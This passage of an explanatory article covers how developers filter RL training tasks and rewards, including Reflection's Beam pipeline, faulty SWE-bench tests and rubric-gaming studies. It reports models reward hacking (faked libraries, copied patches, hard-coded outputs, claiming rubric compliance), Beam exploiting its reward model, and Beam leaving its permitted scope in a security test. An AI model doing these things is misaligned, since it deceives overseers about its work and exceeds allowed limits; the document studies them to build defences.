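*Agent World Model in the Wild*, a later project by some of *Agent World Model*'s developers, combines state checks with model judges. Its tasks require an agent to use websites, MCP services and the command line together. Six agents attempt each task, three of them with a hint, and the task must pass five gates. The table gives gate-by-gate results for the 4-billion-parameter model in the project's experiment mentioned earlier. The average covers three outside benchmarks and 33 tasks like those in training.

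| Gate removed | What the gate requires | Average score | Score on similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 31.9 | 21.6 |
| Solvability | At least one of the six attempts succeeds | 29.3 | 15.9 |
| False claim | A judge keeps its verdict when told that the opposite is true | 27.9 | 13.6 |
| Difficulty | At least one of the three attempts without a hint fails | 26.4 | 7.6 |
| Starting state | The script rejects the untouched starting state | 24.1 | 3.1 |
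| Agreement | The script and two kinds of judge agree on all six attempts | 22.6 | 3.8 |

The untrained model averaged 22.3, so training without the agreement gate barely improved the score. The gate compares the script's verdicts with the judges' on real attempts, including failed ones, so it can expose errors that replaying a reference solution would miss. It also takes a lot of compute, because one judge is an agent that investigates the environment before and after each attempt. Developers use the judges only while building the tasks, and the script alone provides the main reward in reinforcement learning.

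The solvability gate had the smallest effect, but this may be specific to fine-tuning, since the ablation didn't cover reinforcement learning.

The result for the starting-state gate is harder to explain, because the gate led to an average of only 0.05 corrections per accepted task in the main dataset, yet removing it eliminated most of the gain from training. Each version used newly generated data, so some of the difference may come from the particular tasks in each batch. Scores on individual benchmarks also varied. On a test of web browsing, the model scored 44.9 without the solvability gate and 38.5 with all five gates. The low scores without the agreement and starting-state gates are good reasons to keep both, but one run per gate isn't enough to rank the gates reliably.

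## Beam's coding tasks: judges and attacking agents that check the tests

Tests that people wrote for real software have faults too. A programmer usually writes tests to check one change, so the tests may reject a different change that works just as well, or miss mistakes the programmer didn't make. Reflection, a US developer, trained its Beam model partly on tasks built from such changes, after models and agents had searched the tests for both kinds of fault.

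### How often human-written tests are wrong

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from an earlier benchmark. Three software engineers checked each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many faults remained. At least six engineers re-examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention.

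One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentioned that name, so any solution that used another name failed. In another task, the tests covered all three bugs that the original change had fixed, but the description covered only one.

OpenAI picked tasks that o3 struggled with, so 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. At least 16.4% of the benchmark's tasks are faulty (82 of 500). Some models passed unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning shows that it remembered the required parameter from the project's release notes.

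METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, looked for the opposite error. In its paper *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark review 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would have turned down about half of the patches that passed the tests.

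The maintainers rejected some working code for poor style, so not every rejected patch was a false pass. Human programmers also normally get feedback and another try after a rejection. Other patches failed to fix the reported problem or broke something else. The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, and found a valid patch for only one of the 27 tasks. False rejections were probably rarer here because METR didn't pick especially hard tasks.

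OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) later repaired 391 of the tasks and removed 89. The most common repair, made to 228 tasks, was to the grading software or the container. Another 119 tasks needed a requirement added to the description.

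According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve used a model to judge solutions to 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and found that the tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. The rates were 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. Datacurve had an interest in the result because DeepSWE is its own benchmark.

### From a code change to a candidate task

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained mainly for coding, reasoning and agent work. As at Poolside, each coding task comes from a change someone made to a real project, and that change is the reference solution. An agent starts with the project as it stood before the change. It reads the new code, the tests and the build files to work out which libraries the project needs and which tests are relevant. It then sets up the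 project in a container and writes a verifier, running both and fixing errors as they appear.

The pipeline runs the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests with and without the reference solution to check that they give the expected results. Reflection repeats the check through the system that will grade attempts during training, under the same resource limits.

The next checks ask how the tests would treat other solutions.

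In the first static review, judges read the task without running it. They check that:

- the description asks for a definite change, doesn't give away the answer and doesn't depend on a missing attachment or discussion;
- the tests match the description and allow other correct solutions;
- the reference solution is relevant and contains no hard-coded answers;
- the command that runs the tests can't report success when they fail.

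If a description is faulty but repairable, a model rewrites it and the judges assess it again.

The second review, reflection, is stricter, and its judges don't see the reference solution. A judge who has read the solution may not notice that the task description leaves something out. The judges answer three questions: whether a solver could work out every tested requirement from the description and the project, whether the tests enforce what the description requires, and whether a trivial or incomplete solution could pass. Each question goes to three separate model calls, and a valid negative verdict from any of the nine calls rejects the task.

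### The ambiguity judge and the verifier-strength judge

Two agents then run code to examine the task. The *ambiguity judge* looks for correct solutions that the tests reject, and the *verifier-strength judge* looks for incomplete or wrong solutions that the tests accept.

Suppose the task is to add an export command to a calendar program. The description specifies a file of events sorted by date, and a warning if there are no events. The hidden tests export a single event and require the exact warning "No events found".

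The ambiguity judge searches the project for anything that settles the wording, such as a list of standard messages. If it finds nothing, it writes a solution that warns "Nothing to export" and runs the tests on it. The tests reject this correct solution, which shows that they are unfair.

The verifier-strength judge lists the requirements before it sees the tests or the reference solution, so neither can influence how it reads the task. One requirement on its list is sorting events by date. It then compares the list with the tests and finds that no test exports more than one event. Finally, it writes a version that never sorts the events, which passes the tests.

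The verifier-strength judge counts a shortcut only if a solver could find it from the description and the project. An agent in training can't see the hidden tests, so it is less likely to find a gap that only someone who had read them would notice.

Reflection discards tasks that fail these audits. It also limits how many variants of the same change it keeps, balances the programming languages and removes tasks that a reference model solves reliably. The starting pool included Reflection's own tasks, some from vendors, and public collections such as SWE-Gym and *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which has 32,079 tasks in 20 languages. Zhang and colleagues judged the tests for 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks and found that 1,091 of those tasks had tests that rejected correct fixes.

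### Tasks made by removing features

Reflection also makes tasks by deleting a working feature and writing new hidden tests for it, much as CodeMidas does. The project's remaining tests must still pass after the deletion. These tasks tend to involve larger, multi-file changes than tasks built from past changes.

As in CodeMidas, agents search the container for surviving copies of the deleted code. Reflection's agents also try to use anything they find to pass the tests, which shows whether the leak matters. The environment must give consistent results in three separate trials.

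### Terminal tasks and the attacking agent

In a terminal task, an agent might have to repair a server or merge two versions of a program from the command line. The verifier is usually a script that checks files, computed values or running times. Reflection bought some of these tasks from vendors and generated others. It found that public collections didn't meet its standards.

To generate a task, a model writes a description from a web page or a set of required skills. A coding agent then builds the files, reference solution and verifier. The agent has ten rounds to get the task past a set of rules and judges, and the pipeline drops any task that doesn't pass.

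Every terminal task then goes through these checks:

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Reference solution | Earns full reward in five runs out of five |
| Script that does nothing | Earns no reward in five runs out of five |
| Quality review | Passes more than 15 checks by an agent acting as judge |
| Real attempts | A strong model solves the task within a set number of tries |
| Attack | An agent that tries to cheat never earns full reward |

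Five runs will catch a very unstable verifier but can miss a mildly unstable one. If a verifier fails the reference solution one time in ten, it has a 59% chance of passing all five runs.

Real attempts can expose faults that a prepared solution misses, such as a container that lacks a tool the agent needs. A judge reads the successful attempts for signs of cheating or a faulty environment. The filter also discards sound tasks that are too hard for the strong model, and Reflection acknowledges that repeated failure doesn't prove a task is impossible. Some of those tasks might have become useful later. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a small model succeeded in 7.6% of its training attempts at audited tasks it had never solved before training.

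The attacking agent receives a list of known kinds of reward hacking and tries to earn full reward with a wrong or incomplete solution. It can try several approaches, and one success is enough to remove the task. This check is harder to pass than a judge's review because the agent actually tries to fool the verifier. But the agent starts from a list of known tricks, so a task that passes may still be vulnerable to new ones.

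Reflection also had human experts measure how reliable the automated quality checks were, and it rewrote the checks when new faults appeared.

### Cheating during training

Across all subjects, including mathematics and science, Reflection started with several million tasks and kept nearly one million for reinforcement learning. It dropped some tasks because they were faulty and others because they were too easy or too similar, so the reduction doesn't show how many were faulty. It kept removing tasks during training, for example when a model found a new way to cheat on them.

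For coding tasks, the pipeline grades the agent's patch in a separate environment. Reflection originally graded terminal tasks in the container where the agent had worked, but later moved grading out of it because the shared container was too easy to exploit. Dan and colleagues observed the problem on SWE-Bench Pro. When agents couldn't download a software library, a few made a fake one outside the patch. Their solutions passed in the containers where they had worked but failed in clean ones.

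An agent may have copied a correct patch even if the container is clean. In one test of SWE-Bench Pro with internet access, a leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Reflection removes later commits and other traces of the answer from its containers, which prevents one form of copying.

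An agent can also cheat in the patch itself, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. During training, another judge therefore examines every coding or terminal solution that passes. If it classes the solution as a hack, the attempt earns the same reward as a failed attempt of equal length. Reflection updated the judge's rubric as the model found new hacks. It also monitored the model's reasoning for signs of intent to cheat, but didn't use this to set the reward.

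The judge examines only passing solutions, so it can correct false passes but not false rejections. If it wrongly flags an honest solution as a hack, it adds a false rejection. Reflection therefore has to remove unfair tests earlier, which makes the ambiguity judge important. Other judges investigate tasks on which every attempt failed, but this check can miss unfair tests that reject only some correct solutions.

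### Training results

Reflection measured Beam's progress on DeepSWE, which Epoch AI describes as 113 original tasks with hand-written verifiers that check behaviour. At the highest reasoning effort, Beam solved 35% of the tasks when it was 79% of the way through reinforcement learning, and 41% at the end. The difference is equivalent to about seven tasks.

Reflection introduced a harder set of coding tasks between the two checkpoints, at 83% of the run. Search tasks seem to have entered training at the same point, and the later checkpoint also had more training. The gain could have come from any of these, so it doesn't show how well the filters worked.

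The released model combines this coding and reasoning expert with a second expert trained for conversation and safety. It scored 43.3% on a revised version of DeepSWE and 80.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 74.2% and 90.6%. The models differ in too many ways for readers to rank their data pipelines by these scores.

Gray Swan, a security company, tested whether the released model would violate a stated restriction to complete a task. In 6 of 44 episodes, Beam accepted an insecure fix that passed the tests. In a security exercise, it stayed within its permitted scope in all five episodes where it could succeed by doing so, but went outside that scope in four of the five where it couldn't. Without results for a model trained on unfiltered tasks, it isn't clear whether the filters made such behaviour less common.

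### What each layer catches

The layers are designed to catch different faults, and each has an obvious blind spot:

| Layer | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with and without the reference solution | Broken containers, irrelevant tests | Faults that affect only other solutions |
| Static reviews | Missing requirements, leaked answers | Faults that appear only when code runs |
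| Ambiguity judge | Tests that reject correct solutions | Correct solutions it doesn't think of |
| Verifier-strength judge | Tests that accept incomplete solutions | Mistakes it doesn't think of |
| Attacking agent | Verifiers open to known tricks | New tricks |
| Separate grading | Tampering outside the patch | Cheating inside the patch |
| Judge during training | Hacks that pass the tests | Correct solutions that fail |

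Reflection doesn't report how much each layer improves the trained model, but other projects give some idea of what similar checks catch. Dan and colleagues found 161 suspect SWE-Bench Pro tasks by comparing the descriptions, tests and reference solutions. They then examined failed attempts by strong agents and found 54 suspect tasks, 39 of them new. Zhang and colleagues found that reading caught most unfair tests in SWE-Gym. Two models rated the tasks without running any code, and their ratings matched the final verdict on 91% and 95% of tasks.

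Automated reviewers may be worse than human engineers at noticing loose tests. In OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro, human engineers most often chose weak test coverage as the main fault on 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% for agents supervised by a researcher. Reflection's verifier-strength judge may do better because it tries to write a solution that exploits gaps in the tests.

The closest evidence of the effect on training is Zhang and colleagues' comparison of matched task sets. Auditing for unfair tests raised the trained model's benchmark scores, but adding tests to catch false passes made no detectable difference. The new tests caught about a quarter of the false passes, but the model trained with them passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often than a model trained without them in the two runs where the researchers measured this. The benchmarks also accept some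 false passes, so their scores might not show that a model had become more careful. Zhang and colleagues also cite Arctic-SWE, a project that found a gain from stricter tests on a larger set of tasks, but with only one run per condition.

### The cost of rejecting on any negative

Reflection's rule for the second static review makes it hard for a bad task to get through. If a judge notices a flaw 60% of the time and its calls are independent, three calls will all miss it about 6% of the time. But a good task must also pass all nine calls. If each call wrongly rejects 5% of good tasks, the review will discard 37% of them when the errors are independent, and 5% when the calls always make the same mistakes.

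False alarms were common in the two audits that checked for them. Engineers working with Dan and colleagues rejected the complaints about 45 of 200 suspect tasks, most of which were that the description revealed the solution. Zhang and colleagues had two families of models debate 374 tasks, mostly ones the models had rated differently or were unsure about, and the debates cleared 171. Rejecting a task after one objection would have discarded those 171.

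Many faulty tasks are also worth repairing. Of the 141 SWE-Bench Pro tasks whose main fault was a missing requirement, Dan and colleagues repaired 119, usually by adding a short statement to the description. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then had to solve the task from the new text. Their project took 404 hours of engineers' time for 731 tasks, a rate that would be impractical for millions. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes a less laborious compromise for 50 tasks, in which agents make the repairs and people decide the unclear cases.

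Reflection has several million tasks to choose from, so it can lose many good ones without much harm if the losses are random. But the rule could remove hard tasks, the ones Reflection most wants to keep, more often than simple ones, because a long, demanding task has more requirements for a judge to question.

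## Beam's documents and conversations: rules, rubrics and a reward model

Reflection also trained Beam on tasks that tests can't check, including business documents, instructions about style and open-ended conversation. For these, it combined fixed rules, rubrics, votes among judges and a reward model, and regularly compared the results with the opinions of human raters.

Developers had used written criteria as rewards before. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from Anthropic that guides training with one fixed set of principles for every task. More recent methods, such as Rubrics as Rewards (2025), give each prompt its own criteria. A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually a weighted sum:

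$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i g_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}.$$

Here $g_i$ is 1 if criterion $i$ applies to the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault.

### Making a professional task

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, each synthetic office task starts with a real professional document from the web and an occupation from O\*NET, a US database of jobs. An authoring agent writes an instruction in the voice of a manager and assembles two to five source documents, leaving the original unchanged. It also produces the finished work the manager should receive and a weighted rubric for grading other attempts. Many tasks require several files, such as a spreadsheet and a slide presentation.

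The task must then pass eight fixed validators and nine criteria applied by a judge. The judge checks, for example, whether the work is professionally meaningful and difficult, whether the rubric covers it, and whether the reference answer stays hidden. If the task fails, the authoring agent gets feedback on each criterion and can revise it for up to ten rounds.

If the judge missed a particular fault one time in ten, and its verdicts were independent, a task that kept the fault would have a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten rounds. The judge also came from the same model family as the authoring agent, so the two were likely to miss the same faults. For example, if the agent wrote an ambiguous instruction, the judge might well read it in the intended sense and not flag the ambiguity.

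Reflection therefore had a model from a different family check every task that had passed the earlier checks for five kinds of defect, voting three times on each task. About 42% of the tasks passed. The two families therefore disagreed about more than half of the tasks, but we can't tell from this which family was right more often.

A majority vote is more lenient than Reflection's rule for coding tasks, under which a single negative verdict was enough to reject a task. If each independent vote again has a 60% chance of rejecting a flawed task and a 5% chance of rejecting a sound one, a majority of three would reject 65% of flawed tasks and under 1% of sound ones. Rejecting on any negative vote would remove 94% of flawed tasks but also 14% of sound ones.

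### From criteria to a reward

In this invented task, a hospital needs a one-page memo on which of two suppliers should provide its surgical gloves. Supplier A is cheaper, but its gloves contain latex, which a rule in one of the source files prohibits. The table shows how a judge might grade three memos.

| Criterion | Weight | Memo 1 | Memo 2 | Memo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends supplier B because of the latex ban | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
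| Gives the right yearly cost for both suppliers | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| States both delivery times | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compares the suppliers in a table | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lists the source files | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fits on one page | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mentions a discount that isn't in the files | −5 | No | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **Reward with a threshold of 0.7** | | 1 | 0 | 0 |

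Reflection gives a reward of 1 to work that reaches a threshold and 0 to everything else. It chose the threshold through experiments but didn't publish it, so the 0.7 is invented too.

Memo 1 earns the full reward although it recommends gloves the hospital can't use, while memo 2 gives the right advice and earns nothing. If the recommendation had a weight of 7 instead of 3, memo 1 would score 0.50 and memo 2 would score 0.71, so memo 2 would earn the full reward and memo 1 would earn nothing. Reflection sets weights according to the professional consequences of each criterion, but someone still has to notice that the latex ban matters more than the table.

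Because of the threshold, if every attempt at a task scores between 0.4 and 0.6, they all get a reward of 0 and GRPO can't learn from the differences between them. Above the threshold, meeting more criteria doesn't increase the reward, which should reduce the incentive to pad a document that is already good enough.

As with coding tasks, grading happens in a separate sandbox, where the judge has tools to open the files and check calculations and sources. An *integrity judge* looks for shortcuts, such as invented sources or text meant to influence the grader, and any attempt in which it finds one scores 0.

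### Checking the rubric against the goal

As with terminal tasks, attacking agents test each task before training. Some can read the rubric and try to earn credit without doing the work. Others see only what Beam would see, which helps reveal missing information and unintended shortcuts.

Two judges then examine the same finished files. The *rubric judge* checks whether they meet the criteria, and the *goal judge* checks whether they achieve the professional purpose. In the glove example, the rubric judge would accept memo 1 and reject memo 2, while the goal judge should do the opposite. Either disagreement suggests that the rubric needs work. But comparing the judges won't reveal a mistake they both make, such as overlooking the latex ban.

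*WorkGenesis* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses failed criteria to find faulty tasks. Its pipeline also builds office tasks around real documents, then has an independent agent do the work. For each criterion that the work doesn't fully meet, a model decides whether the agent, the task or the rubric is to blame. If the agent wasn't good enough, the criterion stays. If the task or rubric is at fault, the pipeline repairs it without changing the real documents, and an agent tries the task again. If the same criterion is still faulty after three rounds, the task goes back to the start.

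This audit can find unfair or impossible criteria, but it is much less likely to find loose ones because it examines only the criteria that the agent failed. Reflection's attacking agents search for loose criteria directly. Zhu and colleagues also used GLM-5.2 for every part of their pipeline, so their audit lacks the check by a second model family that rejected most of Reflection's tasks.

The resulting data was still useful. After imitating GLM-5.2 on 20,000 of these tasks, a 35-billion-parameter model improved from 13.4% to 25.2% on APEX-Agents, a test of long tasks in banking, consulting and law. The gain comes from the whole process, including learning from a much larger model, so it doesn't show how much the audit contributed.

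### Instruction following: a Python check and a judge

A program can check exactly whether a response follows some instructions, such as a word limit or a ban on certain words. Reflection generated instructions of this kind, each with a Python function to check it, and added the instructions to real requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots.

It first found that training with the Python check alone taught the model to avoid the actual request. The reward therefore has a *double gate*, which requires the Python function to accept the answer and a judge to agree that it addresses what the user wanted. Suppose a user asks why bread rises, and the answer must have exactly three sentences of at most eight words each.

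| Answer | Python check | Judge | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yeast eats sugar in the dough. It releases carbon dioxide gas. The gas makes the dough swell." | Accepts | Accepts | 1 |
| "Bread is nice. Bread is food. Bread rises." | Accepts | Rejects | 0 |
| A clear explanation in six long sentences | Rejects | Accepts | 0 |

Without the judge, the empty answer about bread would get the same reward as the real explanation and be easier to write. Because an answer must also pass the Python check, the reward doesn't depend on a judge counting words correctly, and the judge only has to decide whether the answer is a genuine attempt to help.

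Other instructions need a judge to check each criterion. Reflection bought writing, planning and summarizing tasks with an average of 21.8 criteria each, and rewarded an answer only if it met all the required ones. This produced more answers that were fully correct than averaging the criterion scores or giving partial credit did.

An all-or-nothing reward requires a capable model and an accurate judge. With 22 independent criteria, a model that meets each one 80% of the time would get the reward less than 1% of the time. If it met each one 95% of the time, it would get the reward about a third of the time. If the judge wrongly rejected 2% of the criteria that an answer met, 36% of perfect answers would get no reward.

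In longer conversations, the model also has to keep track of which instructions still apply. A user might ask for short answers throughout, request French only for recipes, and later allow long answers. Reflection generated conversations like this and rewarded the final answer only if it followed every instruction that still applied. During reinforcement learning, the model's score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, rose by 24.7%. That gain reflects all the instruction data, so it doesn't isolate the double gate's contribution.

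Reflection replaced judges with exact checks in some other tasks. Judges become less reliable as documents get longer, so for some questions about long documents, Reflection started with a database and calculated the answer with a query. It then turned the relevant records into documents and mixed them with irrelevant documents. The model has to find and combine the facts in the text, but a simple rule can check its answer.

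### Conversation: comparison with an anchor answer

Some requests, such as one for advice about a difficult colleague, can have several good answers, and nobody can write a complete list of what makes one better than another. For these requests, Reflection used a *generative reward model*, a language model that compares answers and outputs a verdict.

Each prompt has a fixed *anchor answer* from another model. Reflection chose an anchor only if its factual claims were correct and up to date, and dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which it found none. The reward model compares each of Beam's answers with the anchor on nine attributes:

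- safety, correctness and compliance with any constraints;
- understanding of what the user wants, coverage of the request and helpful initiative;
- focus, clarity and tone.

It then picks one of five levels, from strongly worse than the anchor to strongly better, which the pipeline converts to a number from 0 to 1. Because the reward model was biased toward long answers, the pipeline subtracts a penalty proportional to length. If the levels were evenly spaced and the penalty were 0.05 per 100 words, a 200-word answer rated "better" would score 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65, the same as a 700-word answer rated "strongly better" (1 − 0.35 = 0.65).

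Judges may also favour whichever answer they read first. Reflection kept the order the same for all attempts at a prompt, so that any such advantage would apply to the whole group. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes any advantage the attempts share equally. The correction is imperfect with five levels, because an answer already at the top level can't be rated any higher.

Reflection dropped *pointwise scores*, which rate each answer on its own, because the scores within each group spanned only about a quarter of the available range. GRPO rescales scores within a group, so a narrow range isn't necessarily a problem, but if the real differences are that small, random errors can easily outweigh them. Reflection also tried using the reward model's numerical confidence in its preference, but this gave almost the maximum reward even when two answers were equally or almost equally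 good.

The anchor had to be hard to beat. If it was weak, almost every answer received the top level from the start, so the levels did little to distinguish answers during training. Anchors from mid-sized models became too easy to beat by the end of training.

### How Beam exploited its reward model

Reflection tracked conversational quality during training with a separate judge and held-out prompts. With the first training recipe, the score rose early and then collapsed because Beam had learned to exploit its reward model. Stronger judges and better anchors stopped the collapse in the second recipe, but progress soon levelled off. After Reflection fixed further reward hacks, the score rose throughout the third run and finished above all the earlier ones. Reflection made several changes at once, so the runs don't show which fix mattered most.

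Some bad habits came from other training tasks. Beam had practised office work with simulated users who didn't give all the necessary information at once, so it learned to ask for more. It then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation. Reflection added two graders to the conversation reward, one to penalise unnecessary content, such as needless questions, and one to penalise answers that held back useful content. It set each penalty's strength by how often human raters agreed that the fault was real. The unnecessary questions became less common.

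Beam also exploited the judge that graded a set of factual questions. The judge first used a five-level scale that rewarded confident and hedged answers differently. It inferred confidence from the wording, so Beam learned to use wording that the judge rewarded. Reflection replaced the scale with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of being right is above 50%.

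A habit that is rare before training can still take over. Reflection modelled its growth as

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi),$$

where $\pi$ is the share of answers with the habit and $L$ is its log-odds, $\ln(\pi/(1-\pi))$. The value $g$ measures how much better these answers score than others in the same group, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant fitted to one earlier run. For the same $g$, the log-odds grow about five times as fast when half of the answers have the habit as when 5% do. A small bias in the reward model can therefore have little visible effect at first and then spread a habit quickly. Reflection measured $\pi$ and $g$ before training and used the forecasts to act against habits such as unnecessary formatting.

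### An experiment on gaming rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues studied the same problem in a controlled experiment. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A single judge supplied the rewards, either the fairly weak GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies then scored the same answers with the same rubrics, but these scores were not used in training.

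Every 25 training steps, they looked at criteria that the training judge had just begun to accept and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits rejected by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
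| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | Between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | Between 19% and 28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak judge, more and more of the model's apparent progress came from the judge's mistakes. A test of the judge before training would have missed this, because the model's answers changed as it learned what the judge would accept. In reinforcement learning, the false-pass rate $b$ in the purity formula therefore depends on the model being trained as well as on the judge.

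The judges made three common kinds of mistake, each accounting for roughly a third of the cases. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted something on the right topic that didn't meet the criterion. In the glove example, a judge might accept the cost of one supplier instead of both, assume an unstated reason for choosing B, or give credit for any mention of latex. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake, but about a seventh as many.

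A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but without them it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

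The rubrics probably encouraged this, since 90.2% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a warning. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding something undesirable or on checking that a claim was true. Listing the facts that a medical answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues note that they ran each version only once and that this explanation rests on correlations.

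### Changing how the points add up

A weighted sum also lets easy criteria make up for a serious mistake, as they did in memo 1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this effect in medical training. After reinforcement learning, a 4-billion-parameter model's score on detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One of these was that the advice to see a doctor shouldn't be buried in the text.

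The paper's remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. Each group also has a clause that cancels its credit if the answer contains a serious failure, such as delaying urgent care. If the recommendation and the costs formed one group in the glove rubric, memo 1 would score 0.4 instead of 0.7, because its correct costs would earn nothing alongside the wrong recommendation.

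Grouping raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8 and the detailed score to 35.0, recovering a little over a third of the loss. The harm also depends on the subject. In medicine, two judges that saw no rubric usually preferred the untrained model, but in creative and other writing they almost always preferred the trained one.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly dropped 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step so that the model couldn't rely on the same easy points. All attempts at a prompt were scored on the same remaining criteria, which kept their scores comparable. They also measured quality with a stronger judge whose scores weren't used as rewards. Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from this judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%.

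Dropping half of the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. But the runs that kept all the criteria had peaked at 31.2% in medicine and 67.5% in science, so stopping them at their peak would have worked better than continuing to train with half the criteria dropped. Finding the peak requires a judge that the model hasn't been trained to satisfy. Yang and colleagues used the stronger judge only for periodic checks because it cost 20 times as much.

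### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

Rubrics can also contaminate the demonstrations used for supervised fine-tuning. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model that could see the rubric write answers, trained a student to imitate them without seeing the rubric, and then applied reinforcement learning. The student increasingly wrote that it had met the criteria instead of meeting them. For a task that required a physics derivation, the student described what the derivation covered and wrote that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric, and the judge gave the answer full marks.

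A keyword search found such language in 75.2% of the model's answers. Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade those answers, telling it to give no credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone. The model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

The problem almost disappeared when the student instead wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, even though the teacher could still see the rubric. After reinforcement learning, only 1.7% of the answers contained the suspicious language, and stricter grading lowered the score from 0.894 to 0.889. The first student may have learned to write about the rubric from the finished demonstrations, but the experiment doesn't establish why the methods differed. A developer who lets a teacher see the rubric should at least check its demonstrations for remarks about it.

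### Why human labels remain the reference

In Reflection's system, fixed rules give exact checks on narrow questions. Rubrics tie a grade to the facts of a particular task, and the goal judge can catch something important that the rubric left out. The reward model can rank conversations for which nobody could write a complete rubric. Everything except the fixed rules relies on a model's judgment, and adding more models can't settle every disagreement. In the medical experiment, the same three models reversed their preference when the rubric was removed.

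Reflection therefore collected new human ratings every two weeks on answers that the latest versions of Beam and comparable outside models gave to 200–300 prompts. Five people rated each pair of answers, and the final label was the average of the three ratings that agreed most. Reflection periodically used the labels to recalibrate the reward model and the separate judge that tested conversational quality.

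Fresh labels matter because people's priorities changed as the model improved. When Beam's answers were weak, coverage influenced people's preferences most, but focus became more important later. A reward model calibrated only on the early labels could have kept rewarding longer, fuller answers after people began to prefer more focused ones. Old labels also can't show how people would react to a trick the model has just learned.

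Human raters also provided a final check on the separate judge. It compared Beam with six other models on 455 prompts, and Reflection converted the results into Elo ratings, which predict how often one competitor will beat another. With GLM-5.2 fixed at 1,000, Beam scored about 1,044. The predicted win rate is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(1044-1000)/400}} \approx 0.56.$$

Reflection predicted that human raters would prefer Beam in 56.5% of comparisons, and they preferred it in 56.3%. Such a close match is partly luck, since even 1,000 independent comparisons would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. The result also covers only one pair of models, and the judge could get the average right while misjudging many individual answers. Still, it is evidence that Beam's gains over GLM-5.2 were visible to people and did not appear only in grades given by models.

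Human labels have weaknesses too. Raters can miss a false claim in a confident answer, and averaging only the three closest ratings removes some real disagreement along with the noise.

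## BARRED: debate among models as a filter

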